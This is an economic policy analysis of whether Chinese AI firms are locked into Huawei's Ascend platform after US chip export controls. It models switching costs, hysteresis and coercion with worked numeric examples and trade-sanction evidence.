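The most direct estimate of the time and money needed for porting dates from August. ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report in which one researcher said that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. This is only one person's estimate, and it was made before DeepSeek published most of its work.

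On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its low-level libraries, including those that multiply matrices and pass data between chips. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the complete system it uses to serve models on Ascend. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that adapting inference software to Ascend had previously taken substantial time and paid off slowly. If DeepSeek did start on CANN in spring 2025, it took about a year and a half to get from first attempts to publishing production code, which other firms can now use as a starting point.

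Bernstein's figures, reported in 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026), give a measure of the port's quality. An Ascend 950 brings in 118 yuan an hour running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, while Nvidia's GB200 brings in 318 running the same model. The Ascend earns 37% as much, though its peak arithmetic speed is about a fifth that of the B200 processor inside the GB200. Inference depends heavily on memory, which may account for much of the gap between those two ratios. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor software cripples Huawei's chips, at least for a model whose developer has tuned its code for them.

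Bernstein concludes that Chinese firms have already replaced CUDA for inference. At 60% utilisation, an Ascend cluster pays for itself in 11.4 months, seven months sooner than a GB200 cluster. But a GB200 costs three times as much in China as in the United States. At the American price, a GB200 cluster would pay for itself in around six months if the chips make up most of its cost. Buyers who choose Ascend for its shorter payback time are therefore responding to the price of restricted goods, so their choice isn't evidence that CANN has locked them in.

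Training is less settled. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited industry sources. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe Huawei's stack as already mature and think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Bernstein also expects Nvidia to have difficulty keeping its advantage in training. A successful V5 trained on Ascend chips would be much better evidence than these forecasts.

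### What loosens the hold

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a programming framework that passes instructions to the chip's own software, rather than directly in CUDA. Huawei offers a plug-in, torch_npu, that lets standard PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, considers that this lowers the biggest single barrier to switching.

Kernels, one level down, are the short programs that perform a model's heaviest calculations. Engineers tune them closely to a particular chip. DeepSeek's September release added Ascend support for TileLang, a kernel-writing language that also works with Nvidia's chips. Engineers still have to tune a kernel written in such a language for each chip, but they don't have to start from scratch.

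A translation layer automatically converts CUDA instructions for another chip, usually with some loss of speed. Huawei's latest software, CANN Next, instead copies CUDA's way of organising work on the chip and offers near replacements for its functions, according to Wccftech. Wccftech also quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms planned to use Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chip more widely, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. Huawei is adapting its product to skills that developers already have, as typewriter makers did in the 1890s.

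All of these make it easier to leave Nvidia, and most of them also make it easier to return. In the invented example, Ascend's lead of 120,000 projects was too large for a relaxation to overcome. If half of each side's projects ran equally well on both chips, those projects would favour neither, and the effective lead would shrink to 60,000, well under the threshold of 100,000. An engineer who learns CANN Next also keeps most of the habits needed for CUDA, so Huawei's quickest way of attracting developers also makes it easier for them to leave.

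The most heavily tuned code is the hardest to move. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V4 Can Run on Huawei Ascend*, an article on a developer site and not a strong source, puts the remaining incompatibility between CANN and CUDA at 5%, concentrated where performance matters most. It says a full move takes months of low-level rewriting in close cooperation with the chipmaker, and predicts that AI coding tools will lower the cost.

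AI coding tools are well suited to porting kernels. A computer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the answers match and time both, so an AI system can try thousands of variants without a person reading each one. If that cuts a port from months to days, a large stock of old code will no longer do much to keep developers on either platform. Experience of running large clusters would still matter, because a training run can fail on ten thousand chips even if its kernels pass their tests on one. The tools have two human benchmarks to beat, DeepSeek's year and a half and the 50% surcharge.

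Easier porting would first make developers less tied to CUDA, since most existing code is written for it. This would help Huawei in the short run. Later, it would also make it easier for developers to leave CANN if better American chips came back on sale. A policymaker who expects AI to do most of the porting should therefore worry less that software will make the loss of leverage permanent.

### Where the model misleads

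In Arthur's model, new adopters can always get the technology they choose. But Chinese developers often can't get enough of either platform's chips, so the growth of each platform's installed base depends on chip production and export licences as well as on what developers want.

This changes the result a good deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese developers want to start 100,000 projects a year, that Huawei can supply Ascend chips for 30,000 of them, and that smuggled and licensed Nvidia chips can support another 10,000. Ascend's lead over CUDA then grows by 20,000 projects a year, even if every developer would rather have used CUDA. After six years the lead is 120,000 and the market looks locked in. If Nvidia could then sell its chips freely, Huawei could still supply only 30,000 new projects a year. The other 70,000 would go to CUDA even if every developer now preferred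 Ascend, and Ascend's lead would shrink by 40,000 a year.

So an open Chinese market can't shift permanently to Ascend until Huawei and other makers of Ascend-compatible systems can supply most of the new demand. Memory production could bring them close to that point between 2028 and 2030. Until then, Huawei's shortages give an American supplier some protection against lock-in, but not if Beijing keeps the market closed.

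However, software can outpace chip production. DeepSeek wrote its Ascend libraries once, and sharing them with every later buyer of an Ascend chip takes no extra factory capacity. The model counts each adopter equally, but one release from a leading laboratory may be worth more than thousands of ordinary projects. CUDA benefits in the same way on a larger scale, because a developer in Beijing can use libraries written anywhere in the world. A count of projects inside China would therefore overstate Ascend's lead.

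In the model, each user also chooses only one technology, whereas a Chinese company can train on Nvidia and serve its customers on Ascend. Arthur allowed for lasting splits in some cases, such as when the benefits of a larger installed base level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. Chinese AI firms similarly differ in their access to Nvidia chips, so a long period with two platforms may be more likely than one platform taking the whole market.

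Shortages and pressure from Beijing can also make a laboratory write for CANN, so clear evidence of lock-in would be a company that released its new code for CANN first despite having plenty of Nvidia chips and no official pressure to avoid them. DeepSeek does not fit that description. Training V5 on Ascend would show that Huawei's platform can train the model, but not that DeepSeek would turn down a better alternative.

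## Working out what it would take to win customers back

How good an American offer must be to win back a firm like DeepSeek depends on the cost of switching and how long the firm expects the offer to last. Trade economists worked out how to calculate this in the 1980s, after American manufacturers had lost markets to foreign rivals while the dollar was very strong. The manufacturers feared that a weaker dollar would not bring those markets back.

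### Why returning takes more than staying

Most economists expected the losses to reverse after some delay. Many businessmen didn't, and Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, showed that the businessmen could be right. (The journal version appeared in 1989.)

Their model follows one foreign firm that decides each period whether to sell in the United States. Entering costs N, which covers marketing, distribution and building a reputation. A firm already in the market pays a smaller amount, M, to stay. Its operating profit Y rises with the exchange rate E, the price of a dollar in the firm's own currency. V1 is the expected future value of having been in the market this period, V0 is the expected future value of having been outside it, and δ converts next period's money into today's. A firm outside the market enters if

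Y(E) − N + δV1 > δV0

and a firm inside it stays if

Y(E) − M + δV1 > δV0

Let E1 be the exchange rate at which an outsider is indifferent, and E0 the rate at which an insider is. At those rates the two sides of each condition are equal, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

Y(E1) − Y(E0) = N − M

If entering costs $50 million and staying costs $10 million, the firm needs $40 million more profit to enter than to stay. When the exchange rate lies between E0 and E1, we can't tell whether the firm is in the market without knowing whether it was there before.

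A small movement of the dollar inside that range changes how much an exporter sells but not whether it exports. A rise past E1 brings new firms in, and they stay when the dollar falls back, unless it falls below E0. Baldwin and Krugman imagine the dollar rising far enough to attract the firm, then returning to its old level and staying there forever. In their model, imports never return to their old level, as they eventually would if the effect were only a lag.

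Baldwin and Krugman show that this effect can persist across a whole economy, even though one might expect some firm always to be on the point of entering or leaving. Once a large shock has drawn in every firm that finds entry worthwhile, the next firm in line needs a still stronger dollar to enter, and the firms that have just entered won't leave until the dollar is much weaker.

The model assumes that the seller pays to enter the market, but with AI chips the buyer pays most of the cost of switching back, by porting code and retraining engineers. Nvidia would also have to rebuild some of its sales and support in China. The same logic applies because a seller can cover the buyer's cost with a discount.

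### A cloud firm's decision

Suppose a Chinese cloud firm now runs on domestic chips. It would earn *a* dollars more per year with foreign chips, but each switch between systems costs it *S* dollars. The firm discounts future money at a rate *r* and faces a chance *h* each year that one of the two governments will cut it off again.

Let V be the value of being on foreign chips, compared with staying on domestic ones. Over the year the firm gains a. At the end of the year it either loses access, with probability h, and pays S to move back, or starts the next year in the same position. So

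V = [a − hS + (1 − h)V] / (1 + r)

which rearranges to

V = (a − hS) / (r + h)

The firm has to pay S to get there, so it returns only if V is greater than S:

**a > (r + h)S + hS**

The term (r + h)S is what the firm must earn each year to recover the cost of returning before it expects to lose access. The term hS is the expected yearly cost of having to move back to domestic chips.

A firm already on foreign chips faces a different choice. It can leave now, at a cost of S, or stay and have V. It stays if V is greater than −S, which simplifies to

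**a > −rS**

The chance of a cut-off doesn't affect this firm's decision, because it pays S whether it is cut off or leaves voluntarily. Each year it stays, it postpones that payment and saves rS in interest, so it will tolerate foreign chips that are worse than domestic ones by up to rS a year.

With S at $100 million and r at 10%, the thresholds are:

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Yearly gain needed to return | Yearly gain needed to stay |
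|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | −$10 million |
| 5% | $20 million | −$10 million |
| 10% | $30 million | −$10 million |
| 25% | $60 million | −$10 million |
| 50% | $110 million | −$10 million |

With a 50% chance of losing access each year, the firm can expect two years of supply on average. In that time it has to pay for two moves, which comes to $100 million a year. Adding $10 million of interest on the first move gives the $110 million.

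A ban can do lasting damage where a tax would not, as in the case of a firm that gains only $5 million a year from Nvidia chips. If Washington imposed a tax that turned this gain into a $5 million loss, the firm would keep using Nvidia chips, and removing the tax would return it to its original position. A ban would force the firm to switch to domestic chips. When the ban ended, the same $5 million gain would be too small to bring it back, even if everyone knew access would be permanent.

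The gap between the gain needed to stay and the gain needed to return is $120 million a year when h is 50%, and only $20 million when h is zero. Most of what would look like a permanent loss of customers in this example comes from doubt about future supply, which could in principle go away.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes every move is instant, although DeepSeek took about a year and a half to get its code working well on Ascend. It also assumes a cut-off costs a firm only S, but losing access in the middle of a large training run could cost much more than porting software. On the other hand, chips that a firm owns keep working after a cut-off, so the firm could put off the move back for years. The formula therefore fits rented computing better than purchased chips.

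It also assumes that a firm that loses access never returns a second time. Allowing further returns on the same terms would not move the threshold, because a return at the threshold is worth exactly nothing after costs, and so is the chance to repeat it.

Treating the yearly gain as constant is a more serious simplification. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) let the price of a firm's output wander at random and treated an idle firm as holding an option to enter, much like an option to buy a share. When conditions may soon change, waiting has a value that the firm gives up by acting. The price that triggers entry is therefore higher than running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and the price that triggers exit is lower than running costs minus interest on the exit cost. The $10 million and −$10 million in the table's first row are exactly those interest charges,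 so Dixit's result implies that the true triggers lie further apart.

A simplified version of Dixit's approach shows by how much. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is zero, the firm may switch as often as it likes, and the yearly gain follows a random walk that typically moves by σ over a year. The firm then returns when the gain reaches x and leaves when it falls to −x, where

x − tanh(λx)/λ = rS, with λ = √(2r)/σ

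and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function. If σ is $10 million, x is about $29 million, almost three times the trigger without uncertainty. If switching cost only $1 million, the interest on it would be $0.1 million a year, but the firm would still wait for a gain of about $5.4 million. This is the more surprising half of Dixit's finding, that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. A Chinese firm that doesn't know whether Huawei will meet its roadmap for 2028 has a reason of this kind to put off a decision, whichever system it now uses.

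However, *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a later theoretical paper, found that the effect of greater volatility on the gap depends on the process that generates the volatility.

### Keeping both systems

Firms can also reduce S by running both systems. The two moves in the formula need not cost the same. If returning costs S1 and moving back costs S2, the condition becomes

a > (r + h)S1 + hS2

A firm that returns to Nvidia but keeps some work on Ascend might lower the cost of moving back to Ascend from $100 million to $20 million. At a 50% chance of a cut-off, the gain it needs from returning falls from $110 million to $70 million, so keeping the second system is worthwhile only if its upkeep is less than $40 million a year. At a 5% chance, the saving is $4 million a year, and most firms would probably not bother.

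If the firm had also kept its CUDA code and engineers while it was on domestic chips, so that each move cost $20 million, it would return for a gain of $22 million a year plus upkeep. Such firms are the easiest to win back, but a renewed threat to cut them off would have less force, because each would lose the yearly gain and pay $20 million instead of $100 million. A high risk of a cut-off makes keeping both systems worthwhile, so the customers an unreliable supplier wins back will mostly be those who can leave again cheaply.

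### Discounts and promises

If foreign chips were worth $40 million a year to a firm that faced a 50% chance of a cut-off, Nvidia could win the firm back with a discount of $70 million a year or a single payment of about $117 million at the start. The two governments could instead persuade the firm that the chance of a cut-off was below 15%, and it would return at the existing price.

Nvidia might also offer insurance. Promising to pay for the move back would lower the threshold from $110 million to $60 million, which is still too high for this firm. Promising to refund both moves would lower it to $10 million, but at a 50% yearly chance of a cut-off, Nvidia should expect that promise to cost $100 million a year, more than the discount. The insurance is cheap only if access is likely to last, which Nvidia doesn't control.

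Bernstein's payback times for inference give a rough estimate of the yearly gain from foreign chips. A firm that spends $100 million on Ascend chips recovers the money in 11.4 months, so it earns about $105 million a year. The same budget spent on Nvidia's GB200 would earn about $65 million a year at the chips' price in China and about $200 million at their American price. At the Chinese price, the gain from foreign chips is therefore −$40 million, and even a firm already using Nvidia chips would switch to Ascend for inference. At the American price, the gain is +$95 million, and a firm with a switching cost of $100 million would return to Nvidia if it put the chance of a cut-off below about 42%.

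A firm with twice the chip budget would gain about twice as much from returning, while its porting costs would hardly change. It would return even at a 50% chance of a cut-off. Large cloud firms should therefore come back first, if they can. But these estimates probably overstate the gains, because plentiful cheap chips would lower the price cloud firms can charge per query.

Using leverage makes it harder to recover more of it. If a government wins customers back and then threatens to cut them off, every other firm will expect a higher chance of a cut-off (h). If h rises from 10% to 25%, the gain a firm needs to return doubles from $30 million to $60 million. Firms already on foreign chips would stay, since h doesn't affect their decision, but those still deciding whether to return would be harder to win.

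The cost of meeting safety conditions reduces the same gain. A firm that gains $30 million a year from using Nvidia chips would accept a safety mechanism that cost it up to $40 million a year before it left. If the same firm had already moved to Ascend and saw a 10% chance of being cut off, it would need the whole $30 million just to return, so it would accept no additional burden.

### What studies of trade have found

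Economists have measured sunk costs most carefully for exporters. *Market Entry Costs, Producer Heterogeneity, and Export Dynamics* (Das, Roberts and Tybout, 2006) estimated them for 136 Colombian plants that made leather goods, knitted fabrics and basic chemicals between 1981 and 1991. Entering export markets cost an average of between $344,000 and $430,000, depending on industry and plant size. Plants that did enter paid considerably less, because they tended to enter when their entry costs happened to be low.

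A firm's past exporting also predicts whether it exports now. According to *The Decision to Export in Colombia* (1997), past exporting raised a plant's probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points. *Firm Dynamics and Trade* (2020), a review of the field by Alessandria, Arkolakis and Ruhl, likewise found that past exporting is the main predictor of current exporting. Much of this evidence comes from Colombian factories, which are very different from AI data centres, so it is better evidence that past exporting matters than of how much it matters.

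A former exporter's advantage over newcomers wears off quickly. *An empirical model of sunk costs and the decision to export* (Roberts and Tybout, 1995) found that plants returning after one year away paid much less to start exporting again than first-time exporters did, but plants away for longer had no significant advantage. If CUDA skills faded as fast, a complete break of two or three years would do most of the damage a ban could do. But Chinese firms haven't had a complete break, since they still buy some Nvidia chips and rent others abroad.

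Early tests on whole economies found much less. Parsley and Wei (1993), in *Insignificant and Inconsequential Hysteresis*, used American trade data to test the predictions that trade depends on past exchange rates as well as current ones, and that volatility affects firms' decisions to enter or leave. They found little support for either. *Hysteresis in Exports* examined manufacturing exports from Germany, Japan and the United States and found strong evidence of hysteresis only for Japan.

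Campa (2000), in *Exchange Rates and Trade*, helps explain how the effect can be real for firms but small for a country. Sunk costs strongly affected which Spanish manufacturers exported, but when the currency lost 10% of its value, new exporters added only 1.5% to export volume. Most of the adjustment came from firms that already exported. Campa also found no link between exchange-rate uncertainty and the decision to export, which is a reason for caution in applying Dixit's result.

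How much this should reassure an American chip supplier depends on who the lost customers are. In Das and colleagues' data, plants that had not exported in 1982 produced 2% of chemical exports but 66% of knitted-fabric exports in 1991. If a few large cloud firms account for most of China's demand, one firm switching could change the total more than hundreds of small Spanish exporters did.

More recent work finds larger effects. Campbell (2020), in *Relative Prices and Hysteresis*, compared 360 American manufacturing sectors through the dollar's two large rises, in the mid-1980s and around 2000. The sectors most exposed to trade lost jobs and output, and the losses lasted surprisingly long after the dollar had fallen again. Campbell couldn't rule out that they were permanent, and remarked that there is little practical difference between a permanent effect and a very persistent one. That seems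 right for a government that wants safety mechanisms in place by a certain year.

The evidence closest to the chip case comes from American trade with China, which resumed in 1971 after a complete embargo of two decades. In 1980 Washington cut tariffs on Chinese goods, but the lower rates needed renewal every year. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, found that Chinese exports took as long as 20 years to complete 90% of their response. They then used a model to separate slow adjustment from fear that the higher tariffs would return. They estimated that the yearly chance of losing the lower rates peaked at 81% in 1981 and fell to between 5% and 10% by the late 1990s. In the model, trade made about 90% of its transition by 1985 if firms were certain that the low tariffs would last, but only about a third with the uncertainty included.

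With those estimates in the cloud firm's formula, the gain needed to return would fall from $172 million a year to between $20 million and $30 million. The comparison is loose because the exporters risked higher tariffs, not a complete cut-off. The model also estimates the risk by comparing trade in goods that would have faced large tariff increases with trade in goods that would have faced small ones, so it would count anything else that held back the first group as fear of higher tariffs. Still, the study suggests that customers can return after a very long embargo, and that much of the delay comes from doubt about whether the opening will last.

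Firms can take years to change their expectations about how long a trade policy will last. *Trade War and Peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that firms at first expected the 2018 trade war to end quickly, and that its expected length grew substantially only after 2020. Chinese chip buyers may be just as slow to believe that a relaxation of export controls will last.

The Bundesbank's *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (2026) reports that, across sanctions in general, trade falls by just under 60% on average while they apply, and that how well it recovers afterwards depends on how long they lasted. Sunk costs could explain this pattern, since a longer ban gives more firms time to switch and more of the old connections time to decay, but so could a loss of trust.

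### Telling hysteresis from a lag

If sales to China resumed on the old terms, a lag would mean that purchases climbed slowly back to their former level. Hysteresis would mean that they levelled off below it. Unfortunately, a recovery that takes 20 years looks much like a permanent loss for the first five, so total sales are a poor test. Several narrower observations would say more:

| Observation | If there is only a lag | If there is hysteresis |
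|---|---|---|
| Nvidia makes a small price cut | Purchases rise a little | Almost nothing happens until the cut is large |
| A generous discount ends after a year or two | Purchases drift back down | Many of the firms that returned stay |
| Two similar firms face the same prices, but only one switched during the ban | Their choices converge | Their choices stay different |

The last comparison could mislead. Firms that switched early may have done so because Huawei's chips suited their work. If so, they would have kept choosing Ascend even with no switching cost. The export studies addressed the same problem by following the same plants over many years and allowing for lasting differences between them.

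New firms make it easier to test whether switching costs keep customers with Huawei, because they have no old code to move. If starting on either system costs about the same, a new firm would choose foreign chips when a, the yearly gain from using them, was greater than hS, the expected yearly cost of a cut-off. With a switching cost of $100 million and a 50% yearly chance of a cut-off, a new firm would need a gain of more than $50 million a year, compared with $110 million for a firm already on Ascend. If new firms bought Nvidia chips while established firms of similar size stayed with Huawei, switching costs would be the likely reason. If new firms also chose Huawei, either they feared a cut-off or Huawei's chips suited them better, perhaps because so many other developers already used them.

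A long supply agreement that both governments endorsed would test whether fear of losing access is keeping buyers away, because it would change how long they expect access to last while prices and chips stayed the same. A sharp rise in orders afterward would mean that fear had been holding buyers back, but if orders hardly moved, the cause would be switching costs or the chips themselves.

All of these tests require firms that are free to buy, since orders that need Beijing's approval mostly show what officials permit.

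## Predicting whether a threatened government lets its firms return

A cloud firm decides whether to return to American chips by weighing its own gains against the cost of switching. The Chinese government can overrule that decision, and it has reason to consider effects that the firm ignores. One firm's order hardly changes how much influence Washington has. But if every large firm buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses sales that would help pay for its next chip, and Washington can threaten all those firms at once.

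### Why a promise of supply is hard to believe

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese firms would earn $100 billion a year with free access to American chips. If they used only Chinese chips, and their orders built up the domestic industry, they would earn $60 billion. But if they bought American chips for years while domestic makers went without customers, losing access would leave them with $40 billion. Washington could then demand concessions worth up to $60 billion a year, because giving in would be no worse for China than being cut off. If Washington demanded the full amount, China would be left with $40 billion, less than the $60 billion it would have had by forbidding the imports from the start.

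Both governments could do better than that. If Washington promised never to ask for more than $20 billion a year and kept its word, China would keep $80 billion by importing, and Washington would get $20 billion instead of nothing. But once the Chinese chip industry had withered, Washington would gain by demanding more, and Beijing can see that in advance. Economists call this a commitment problem. It is worse for a supplier that has already cut off access once, because it has shown that it is willing to do so.

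Beijing can protect itself against a cut-off by paying to keep domestic chipmakers in business even while imported chips are better. In the example, a working domestic industry saves $20 billion in any year of a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year, the industry is worth $2 billion a year. It is worth more if Washington also threatens a cut-off without carrying it out, because having the industry reduces the most Washington can demand from $60 billion to $40 billion.

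American politics makes a promise of supply even less believable, because a Chinese official can reasonably doubt that any American policy on chips, strict or lax, will last long. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, trace this instability to who pays for research. The federal government provided 65% of American research and development money in 1960 and 19% in 2024, so technology firms now depend much more on their customers. In 2022, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Strict controls hurt these firms, which lobby against them, and policy swings between strict and lax. Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for companies that lose sales, which would help strict controls last but would not make a promise of supply more believable.

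### What formal models predict

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this reasoning into a model. The players are one dominant country, many other governments, and the firms in those countries, which can combine the dominant country's input with a home-made alternative. Each government first taxes or subsidises what its firms buy. The dominant country then makes every foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, demanding payments or changes in what the firm buys, and a firm that refuses loses the input. A firm accepts if

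V − T ≥ V°

where V is what it earns with the input, T is the cost of the demand, and V° is what it earns without the input. The dominant country asks for as much as it can get, so T = V − V° and the firm keeps only V°. Each input also works better the more firms use it. Using the foreign input therefore takes users away from the home alternative and lowers V°, the only thing the home country gets to keep. So each government does best to ban the foreign input completely and subsidise its own.

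This result depends on the assumptions that the dominant country takes the entire gain from trade and that other governments cannot change their policies after hearing its demands. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome, and in their more general model governments only tend towards it. Their worked example is financial services, where the benefits of everyone using one system are unusually strong. The dominant country and everyone else do better if it can bind itself to take only a small share of what firms earn.

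In the model, a government subsidises the home alternative by the same amount whether or not anyone threatens it, because economies of scale justify the subsidy anyway. It restricts the foreign input only if it expects coercion. We can therefore infer little about whether Beijing fears coercion by Washington from its subsidies for chip plants, and more from its import restrictions. But real governments sometimes restrict imports only to protect producers, because a restriction costs the treasury less than a subsidy.

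Complete separation may also be more than security requires. Clayton and colleagues find that power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches full control of an input. In the standard model of substitution they use, losing an input that takes a share *s* of spending multiplies a buyer's costs by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily other inputs can replace it.

| Foreign share of spending | Cost multiple if ε = 3 | Cost multiple if ε = 1.5 |
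|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 400 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 44 |
| 56% | 1.5 | 5.2 |

The 56% is the estimated foreign share of the computing that Chinese firms use at the end of 2026, which is only a rough proxy for the foreign share of spending. China has probably already gained most of the security it can get for work where its own chips are good substitutes, such as much of inference. Losing foreign chips could still do severe damage to frontier training, where Chinese chips are poor substitutes. A government worried only about coercion might therefore admit imports for work its own chips do well long before it admits them for frontier training.

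Firms and governments also respond differently to the same demand. In a related paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare threats against private firms with threats against their government. A firm considers only how complying would affect itself, so the dominant country can ask for things that matter far more to that country than to the firm. Tencent might accept a safety mechanism such as chips that report their location, because they would have little effect on its business, while Beijing would consider what Washington could learn or do if every Chinese data centre contained them.

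In *A Model of the Chip War*, Park (2021) shows how a supplier can lose a customer because of a ban even if the customer's government does nothing. Park bases the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. A leading supplier sells to two manufacturers, and two weaker suppliers could enter the market. At first the leader can undercut any newcomer, so neither enters. A ban then stops the leader from supplying one of the manufacturers for one period. That manufacturer and a weaker supplier can invest in improving the supplier's product and adapting the production line. If they do, the newcomer is still in the market when the ban ends, and the leader loses all its profit from that customer and some of its profit from the other. A longer ban gives the newcomer more time to recover its investment.

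The result depends on suppliers competing and on at least one newcomer being good enough to be worth the investment. If the leader shares profits with the newcomers instead of competing, the manufacturer loses money during the ban and gains nothing afterwards. Park also assumes that the leader's production costs nothing and that factory capacity is unlimited. Huawei and its partners have strict capacity limits, so Nvidia could win back many orders without cutting its prices. In a footnote, Park expects the leader's advantages in cost and technology to drive real newcomers out eventually. A government that wanted them to survive would then have to intervene, but the model leaves out the target's government.

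Ansari summarises a model by Yoon and colleagues, *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains* (2026), that does let the targeted rival respond. One country chooses how strict its controls are, its firms bear the cost of complying, and the rival can innovate or get round the rules. Very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while very lax ones allow persistent evasion, so the most effective controls lie in between. This result requires the rival to innovate more when controls tighten, and people dispute whether China did.

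*Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024) models a conflict in which both countries can restrict exports. The United States withholds semiconductors, China withholds raw materials, and multinational firms decide where to produce. Each government weighs security against economic gain. The assumption that each side has something the other needs offers a partial solution to the commitment problem. If American manufacturers would lose their rare earths when Washington cut off chips, Beijing has less reason to fear a cut-off and can more safely allow imports. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, expects China's licensing of rare-earth exports to constrain American action for a decade. If Beijing agrees, it may trust its own ability to retaliate more than any promise from Washington.

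### Three views of selling chips to China

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended chip sales in 2025 as a way to keep Chinese developers using American technology. According to Triolo, they wanted to sell less advanced chips to keep these developers "addicted" to parts of the American system. Huang stressed that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) adds that lost revenue leaves American firms less to spend on new products, and that restricting the H20 cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

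The best evidence for this view comes from the years when Chinese firms could buy almost anything. Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) reports that Chinese technology companies were reluctant to support domestic chipmakers because foreign products were better and cheaper, so easy access did hold back domestic suppliers. But at that time the Chinese government had not yet decided to stop firms from buying foreign products. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country makes its inputs cheap to encourage dependence, and other governments respond by restricting those inputs. Publicly announcing a plan to make China dependent can only have helped Beijing see the danger. Triolo reports that Beijing reacted badly to the talk of addiction and probably told firms not to buy the H20.

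An Asia Society essay takes the opposite view. It argues that Beijing had been seeking self-sufficiency since 2014, so selling it chips will not persuade it to stop and will only give Chinese laboratories more computing power. A finished Nvidia module, the essay notes, contains memory and packaging that Chinese makers can't yet produce in quantity. Imports could also free some of Huawei's scarce chips for export.

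How much computing a sale adds depends on whether Chinese chipmakers have unsold chips. While Huawei is sold out, importing 100,000 chips adds 100,000 to China's supply. If Huawei had unsold chips and buyers would otherwise have bought 70,000 of them, the same imports would add only 30,000 (treating all the chips as equally good). Selling during a shortage therefore gives China the most extra computing and takes the least business from Huawei. Huang and Sacks could reply that the buyers will write more code for CUDA, but in a shortage that is most of what their strategy can achieve.

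In the Stimson Center essay, Ansgar Baums blames the controls for giving Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. State subsidies had not made Chinese firms want the chipmakers' worse products, but the controls left them no choice. Baums quotes the Chinese technology blogger Boss Dai, who wrote that the American blockade let China rely on markets "rather than pure planning power". Triolo similarly argues that every Chinese plant that can't buy American tools becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to develop theirs.

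Baums and Huang both think that open sales kept Chinese suppliers weak, but they disagree about whether selling again would have the same effect. Baums thinks it is too late, and that China will keep replacing Western technology even if Washington lifts the controls. If what Chinese chipmakers needed was a protected market, there is good reason to expect this, because Beijing can keep Nvidia out once Washington stops doing so.

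### What the controls changed

The history of China's main state chip fund gives some support to the Asia Society essay. The fund raised roughly $20 billion in 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, according to Baums. The Daily Caller News Foundation puts the third phase, launched in 2024, at about $47.5 billion. Just over half of the total came before the October 2022 chip ban. The second phase was 60% larger than the first, and the third was 48% larger than the second, so the fund's growth rate did not rise after the ban. These headline amounts cover only one fund and exclude companies' own spending.

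October 2022 is also a poor dividing line, because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019, the year of the fund's second phase. Only the 2014 phase clearly came before the restrictions. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* tracks the growing pressure through additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that face special export restrictions. Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

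Huawei already had its own AI chip, the Ascend 910, before most of the export controls. According to ITIF, TSMC was making it for Huawei in 2019. The controls therefore didn't cause Huawei to start designing AI chips, but they forced it to find another manufacturer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today, describes Huawei as coming back "arguably stronger" through its own innovation and a wider range of products.

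The clearest change after 2022 was in who bought Chinese chips. The fall in Nvidia's market share from about 95% to 34% fits Baums's explanation better than the size of the state fund does. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 ban, and demand for AI chips soared everywhere, so Chinese makers would have received more orders even without the ban. The boom alone doesn't explain why Nvidia's share fell so far, although Beijing's own restrictions explain part of the fall.

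Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect. This allowed a cleaner comparison, between Chinese firms that had imported restricted products and firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

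The restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by 89.5%, relative to the comparison firms, and their imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers had replaced only part of the lost American supply. The restricted firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, and their patent applications by 41.3%. Private firms drove this response. Among Chinese companies that supplied the restricted goods, patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, though only from about two a year per 100 firms to about nine.

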